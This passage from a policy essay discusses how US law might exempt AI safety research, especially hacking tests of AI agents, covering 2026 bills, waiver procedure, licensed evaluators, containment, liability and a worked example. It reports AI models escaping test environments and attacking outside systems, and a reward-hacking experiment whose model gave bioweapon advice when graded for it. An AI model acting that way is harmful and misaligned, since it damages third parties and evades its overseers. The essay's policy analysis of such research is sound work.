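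Anthropic ran an experiment that is much easier to defend, although the model it produced looks worse. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed training environments that allowed cheating, to learn what happens when a developer fails to remove them. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. It would also give advice on building biological weapons if the program grading it would reward that. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the simulated hacking scenarios. The result is useful because it identifies a cause of dangerous behaviour that developers can address, but Anthropic had to make a dangerous model to find it.

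A rule based on purpose would probably exempt both projects, since OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a way to make models safer. Any company could describe its work the same way, and an official who has never trained a model would have trouble proving otherwise. The Justice Department's policy on security research is meant to prevent this by requiring that the researcher access a computer "solely" for security purposes, but a developer that sells the model it is testing almost never has only one purpose.

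A rule based on activity, allowing tests on a finished model but no further training, would be easier to enforce. Inspectors could check whether any training had taken place, and independent evaluators who never train models would easily qualify. But the rule would exclude Anthropic's experiment and most attempts to repair a model, since developers usually repair models by training them. It would still allow a pure hacking test whose results went straight to the team building the next model. The rule would therefore also need to limit what the developer could do with the results, and the authority would have to check compliance long after the test ended.

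How much the loophole matters also depends on the kind of relief. A developer gains little by labelling product work as safety research if the exemption only protects an outside laboratory from prosecution over an accident, but it gains a great deal if everyone without an exemption has to stop developing frontier models.

### What a pause would do to safety research

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields or could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its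 staff and rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The incidents were part of the reason for the bill. Sanders and Casar cited break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta when they announced it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

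The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exception for safety research. The bill may still contain one, since the summary is short, but it would be an important exception to leave out. The plan in the summary depends on somebody doing this work, because the new department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The summary does not specify who would do this while the department was still hiring.

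Much would depend on what counts as development. A laboratory that only asks an existing model questions could argue that it is not developing anything. A team that retrains that model to obey shutdown commands would find that harder to argue, even though it would be removing the kind of capability the sponsors fear. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed the bill, so at least some people in the field seem willing to accept the uncertainty.

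The ban's definitions could also discourage testing. According to the summary, the ban covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman abilities. The surest way to find out whether a system fits that description is to modify it, which could itself be the offence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design weapons. Evaluators test for these abilities. If a developer's own test found one, the result could be used as evidence against the developer, so a developer that feared prosecution might prefer not to run the test. Companies that could test image models for CSAM face a similar problem.

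An older proposal left much more room for safety work. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked them to agree on safety protocols during the pause and to redirect their research towards making existing models safer and easier to interpret. Because the pause covered only the training of more powerful models, nobody would have had to prove that work on an existing model was really about safety. Researchers could not have studied dangers that appear only in stronger models, but developers would have had no stronger models to release.

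That approach would be harder to copy now, because existing models can already break into companies. If developers paused only the training of new models, they could still test existing ones, and a test could still spread beyond the test environment. If the pause also covered testing, which the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop, developers would know less about models people already use.

A pause could instead let officials approve exceptions case by case, as the 2014 pause on risky virus research did. But that would again leave one official to decide what counts as safety research.

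Sanders had earlier drafted a bill that avoids the labelling problem almost entirely. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI. An inspector can tell whether somebody is building a data centre without asking what the computers are for. But a safety laboratory that needed a new data centre would also have to wait, while developers could keep running hacking tests in the ones they already had.

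## How should an exemption for this research be designed?

Officials will sometimes misjudge what counts as safety research or whether a laboratory has broken the terms of its exemption. A good design limits the harm these mistakes cause to laboratories and to people whose computers the laboratories might damage. Most parts of such a design already exist in American law or in bills before Congress, but no scheme combines them.

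### The standard advice on waivers

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies publish their standards, treat similar applicants alike, announce how long relief lasts and explain their decisions in writing. Agencies should also consider taking public comments before they grant relief. The recommendation does not specifically address withdrawing relief, the stage at which PredictIt had problems.

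The research behind it, Nielson's *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2018), drew on a survey of nine agencies and interviews at four. The Federal Aviation Administration made hundreds, sometimes thousands, of formal decisions a year, often after a public process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used one of its two programmes once and the other never.

A careful exemption process can be slow. A mine operator that wants to depart from a safety standard must show that its own method is at least as safe, or that following the standard would make the mine more dangerous. The Mine Safety and Health Administration takes comments, sends investigators to the site and issues a proposed decision, which the operator can appeal twice within the government. In 2014 the agency received 64 petitions and granted 23 at least in part. The process takes about nine months on average,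 although officials can speed it up. If an AI laboratory had to wait that long to test a new model, the model would be out of date before testing began.

Nielson thinks relief is most open to abuse when an agency acts on its own initiative, under vague standards and without public comment. He also worries that agencies will write overly broad bans so that they can bargain over the exceptions, and that large firms will navigate the process more easily than small ones. He mainly advises agencies to grant relief rarely and to treat a run of similar requests as a sign that the rule itself needs changing, and ACUS agrees. For example, if an authority had approved ten nearly identical tests on sealed networks, lawmakers could exempt that kind of test for everyone. Officials could then no longer check each laboratory first, so this makes sense only for tests with a good safety record.

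### Licensed evaluators and government testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed that Congress protect testers without licensing them. They suggested extending the safe harbour in a bill on social media research, as it probably leaves out generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour. Several companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

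Klyman and colleagues also argued that safety testing adds no risk of its own, which was reasonable for jailbreak prompts in 2024 but is wrong for tests of hacking agents in 2026. Their approach still suits people who test chatbots by writing prompts, since requiring a licence would burden thousands of them for very little benefit. The stricter features below are for tests that could harm people outside the research.

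The fullest proposal for licensed evaluators is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and give it timely access to their systems, records and staff. A no-action letter cannot compel a developer to provide that access. But developers would choose their own evaluators, so a university team that none of them hired would get no access under the bill.

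States are considering similar rules. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent testing of the most capable models, but the House version does not require it. The two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

There may not be enough evaluators to license. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), relies on government examiners to check developers against binding federal standards. The digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build evaluations that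 reliably measure what they are meant to. This matters for licensing because the FRONTIER Act would require officials to find every element of an evaluator's plan adequate. If experts disagree about which methods work, an official could reject almost any plan.

The government already does some testing itself. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. White House policy could also shift back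 toward that priority.

Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal agencies to lead AI testing with help from the National Laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her October framework would have NIST set standards on several dangers, including agents that escape from secure test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that an aide suggested government experts might test for weapons design while outside testers looked for deception and escape. The framework has no legislative text yet, and how it would be enforced is undecided.

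A National Laboratory could also host tests by independent teams. A team would run its experiment on a sealed government network instead of paying to build its own. But officials would control the schedule and decide which teams could use the network. Government testers can have accidents too, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in August.

### What only a statute can do

An exemption needs a basis in statute because agencies can abolish programmes they created themselves, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did with its no-action programme. Congress can also bind state prosecutors and private plaintiffs, which no federal agency can do by issuing a letter. But statutes are slow to pass and amend, so Congress should write the protection and the procedure into the law and leave technical details, such as containment methods, to regulations.

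Drug research offers a good precedent. The Drug Enforcement Administration can exempt a registered researcher from prosecution under federal, state and local law for possessing, distributing or dispensing the substances in a study. Under eCFR's *Administrative Functions, Practices, and Procedures* (1971), the applicant describes the risks to society and the measures against them, and the agency replies with a letter that states the limits of the exemption. The exemption ends if the agency suspends or revokes the researcher's registration, but the researcher keeps "perpetual" protection for what they did while the exemption was in force.

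This exemption is still discretionary, since the agency may refuse it. But it solves two of the worst problems with a no-action letter: state prosecutors never agreed to the letter, and a later administration may want to punish old tests. A federal letter can bind state prosecutors here because Congress gave the attorney general that power in the Controlled Substances Act.

An exemption for AI research would have to specify whether it covers accidents, a question that drug research seldom raises. If it covers only attacks on the laboratory's own network, it protects conduct that is already legal. It should also cover an unintended escape, provided the laboratory was following its containment rules.

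State officials would probably object, since the victims of an escape may live in their states. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, and an exemption could also let them ask for an emergency suspension. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes California, New York and Illinois as aligning on a few core elements, including reporting serious safety incidents, so one report might satisfy several authorities. OpenAI has an interest in uniform rules, but small laboratories would benefit from them too.

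Federal prosecutors could do part of this without waiting for Congress. Nielson's *The Policing of Prosecutors* proposes that they grant waivers in advance and record why they decline to charge someone. The Justice Department already has to answer companies' questions about the foreign bribery law within 30 days, and a favourable answer creates a presumption that the conduct is legal. That presumption comes from a statute, though, so a similar answer about hacking would be weaker.

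### Who qualifies, and for how long

Officials may favor testers they like, and published criteria would make that harder. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. An official who shared that hostility could easily decide that such a group lacked independence. The criteria should therefore cover skills, security and financial conflicts of interest, and exclude applicants' opinions.

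Impostors can also learn from detailed criteria what to claim, and the criteria may exclude a good team with an unusual method. An authority could make such exclusions less likely by letting applicants meet a standard in their own way, much as mine operators can. It should take public comments on the criteria rather than on each application, because comments on a particular hacking test would cause delay and might reveal how to defeat the test.

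The permission should last for a fixed term, so that a laboratory can plan. Three years would be reasonable, because the large laboratory in the earlier worked example needed two and a half years to recover its costs, and a three-year term would often run past an election. Safety conditions could become outdated during a long term, so the authority should be able to tighten them for all laboratories at once, giving them time to adapt. It should not be able to tighten them for one laboratory alone, because an official could then use new conditions to force out a laboratory that had done nothing wrong.

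### Ending an exemption

The authority should have to give written reasons before it withdraws relief, and those reasons should name the broken condition. The first letter withdrawing PredictIt's relief did not name one. This requirement would place little burden on the authority.

Giving a laboratory notice and a chance to correct a breach is riskier, because a careless laboratory stays open in the meantime. But notice can save a full year's results if the laboratory is allowed to finish its study. The correction period should apply only if nothing has escaped and the laboratory has not hidden anything.

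Sanctions should rise with the seriousness of the breach. An authority could begin with a warning, then impose a fine, ban one type of test, suspend all testing and finally withdraw the exemption. If withdrawal is the only sanction, officials must either overreact to a late report or ignore it. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this mistake by requiring officials to revoke an evaluator's licence if they find that the evaluator has failed to comply with any of its obligations, although the regulations might soften that. Small fines may not deter a rich laboratory, which may treat them as an ordinary expense.

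If the authority withdraws relief, the laboratory should have time to store its logs, finish analysing completed runs and hand over long-running tests. PredictIt's academics had no such protection. Illegal images and working attack tools are too dangerous to leave with a laboratory that is closing, so the police or a secure archive should take them, and somebody would have to pay for the storage.

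Researchers who depend on a laboratory's results should be able to challenge the withdrawal of its exemption, even if the laboratory does not. Congress could give this right to registered users of the data, though federal courts would still require a real injury. The authority would face more lawsuits. A hospital near the test might also reasonably ask for an equal right to challenge the exemption, and refusing would be hard to justify.

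### Protecting everyone else

Containment standards should come first, because an open internet connection caused most of Anthropic's break-ins. A good standard requires that the model be unable to reach any machine outside the test, and lets the laboratory choose how to achieve this. Mine-safety officials told Nielson that many of their standards work this way, which may be one reason they receive few requests for exceptions. But a laboratory can easily be wrong in believing it has met such a standard, so someone else has to check.

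Independent inspectors could find errors that the laboratory has missed. The drug rules offer a workable schedule, under which the Drug Enforcement Administration intends to inspect manufacturers of the most tightly controlled drugs every year and others according to their record. Its inspectors normally need consent or a warrant, except when there is imminent danger to health or safety. Inspectors who understood the set-up of AI tests would be scarce, and developers could pay them much more.

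Incident reports would give the authority a warning before a serious accident. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and it counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. This deadline improves on the one in the SANDBOX Act, which can pass before anyone discovers the harm. However, starting the deadline at discovery gives laboratories a reason not to look for incidents, so they should also have to search their logs regularly. Prosecutors should not be able to use an honest report as evidence against the laboratory, although they could still build a case from other sources.

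An authority also needs the power to stop a test at once. The FRONTIER Act has a detailed procedure for dangerous models that a laboratory exemption could adapt:

- The Commerce Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. In that case, the Secretary must explain in writing why it could not wait.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
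- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
- Courts can review a final order, but generally not a provisional one until a final order follows.

For this research, the bill's emergency power would need a lower threshold and a much shorter schedule. The power applies only to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably not have met that threshold. For a laboratory test, any loss of containment should be enough to trigger it. The schedule should be shorter because many tests last only weeks. Giving reasons within two days and holding a hearing within ten would be demanding, but the officials would be examining one test rather than a whole company.

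### Who pays for an accident

A lawsuit could still ruin a laboratory with a secure exemption, so there is a case for limiting private suits. But banning them outright would leave victims to bear their losses and give the laboratory less reason to be careful. The FRONTIER Act goes too far towards a ban. It would give licensed evaluators immunity from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Yet this immunity probably would not cover an ordinary break-in during an evaluator's own test, the accident a laboratory most needs to worry about. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

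A better bargain would limit the laboratory's liability in exchange for guaranteed payment to victims. The laboratory would carry insurance and pay a victim's actual losses up to a fixed amount, whether or not it had been careless. In return, the victim could not sue for more unless the laboratory had recklessly broken its containment rules. Congress made a similar bargain for nuclear power in 1957, when it required reactor operators to carry insurance and capped their liability.

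Victims would be paid quickly without having to prove what a machine's owner had intended. Those with very large losses would do worse unless a public fund covered the rest of their losses. Insurers would also have to charge careless laboratories more, or laboratories would lose the incentive to spend money on containment. The politics are also difficult. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

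### The price of security

The harder it is to withdraw an exemption, the more careful an official has to be about granting one. Suppose a safe laboratory produces results worth 10 in total, while an unsafe one produces nothing useful and does harm worth 1 each day it stays open. If the authority can close an unsafe laboratory after 10 days, the harm totals 10, so approving an applicant makes sense as long as it is more likely to be safe than unsafe.

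If notices and appeals stretch those 10 days to 100, the harm from the same mistake rises to 100, and the official should refuse anyone with more than about a 9% chance of being unsafe. Many good laboratories would fail that test, especially new ones with no record.

An emergency power recovers much of the difference. If it stops nine out of ten unsafe laboratories within 10 days and the tenth still takes 100 days to stop, the average harm is 19. The official can then accept applicants with up to about a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. Immediate suspension could therefore help laboratories too, provided officials cannot use it for paperwork violations.

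Real officials would probably be more cautious than the example suggests, because the public will blame them for a break-in but will never hear about a study they prevented. Fear of lawsuits may matter less, since Nielson found that very few of the decisions he studied reached a court. That is mildly reassuring, though companies may avoid suing an agency whose goodwill they need.

### One missed check under three packages

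Suppose a company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and an independent team wants to measure how well the model can hack. The team uses its own machines, so the developer cannot cut off its access. The team needs to work quickly because criminals can download the model too.

The team's exemption requires a second person to confirm before every run that the test network is closed. In the third month, nobody signs the check for one of 200 runs. The logs show that the network was closed and nothing got out. The team itself reports the lapse, but a new official who dislikes the programme wants to end the exemption.

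The table compares three packages, each in a good but realistic version. The waiting times and terms are rough assumptions.

| | Improved staff letter | Sandbox agreement | Statutory authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law needed | No | Yes, unless the regulator already has the power | Yes |
| Wait before testing | About a month | Five or six months | Nine months for a first licence, then days for each new model |
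| Length | One year | Two years, renewable | Three years, renewable |
| Who is bound | The office that signs | The authorities that sign | Federal and state prosecutors, with a limit on private suits |
| Checks on the team | Its own reports | A supervisor follows the test | Inspection, log searches and insurance |
| Response to a minor breach | 30 days to correct it, under the staff's own policy | 30 days to correct it, under the agreement | A warning or small fine first |
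| Court review of withdrawal | Doubtful | Yes, if the law provides for it | Yes |
| Earlier tests after withdrawal | Open to prosecution | Depends on the agreement | Permanently protected |

A staff letter from the Justice Department lets the team start while the model is still new. After the missed check, the staff's policy gives the team 30 days to respond. The team changes its software to require two signatures before any run, and most officials would accept that. But the new official could cancel the policy and, a day later, the letter, and a court would probably regard both as decisions about whom to prosecute.

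The test would still be legal without the letter, because the team is attacking its own machines. The team would lose only the protection the letter gives if the model later escapes. A team willing to take that risk could carry on, although its university or funder might not let it.

The sandbox agreement is more secure, but a team that applied after the model's release would miss the months when its results were most useful. The team would need an agreement already in place that covered any new open-weight model. The supervisor would then already know about the missed check and could confirm that the network had been closed, which would make the official's case hard to defend. The official could still wait and refuse to renew the agreement. An agreement signed only by a regulator also would not protect the team from prosecutors.

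Under the statute, a team that had registered in advance could notify the authority and begin within days. The team would get a warning for the missed check, and the official could not withdraw the licence over a single minor breach. If the official tried anyway, the team could keep testing during its appeal. However, if the statute required a licence for hacking tests, withdrawal would be much more serious, since the team could no longer lawfully continue without one.

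If the network had been open for an hour and the model had reached an outside server without doing any damage, the statutory authority could have suspended testing that day and held a hearing within ten days. A sandbox supervisor would probably have noticed as well. Under the staff letter, any response would have depended on the team searching its own logs and reporting what it found. OpenAI's decision to carry on after its June alert showed that this is a weak safeguard.

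The statute is the best option for a team that has already registered, but an unregistered team can only get an exemption in time through a letter. An authority could offer both, with the letter covering a single test while the team's licence application is processed. The letter should carry the same containment, inspection and reporting rules as the licence. Otherwise, careless teams would have a reason to keep applying for letters.
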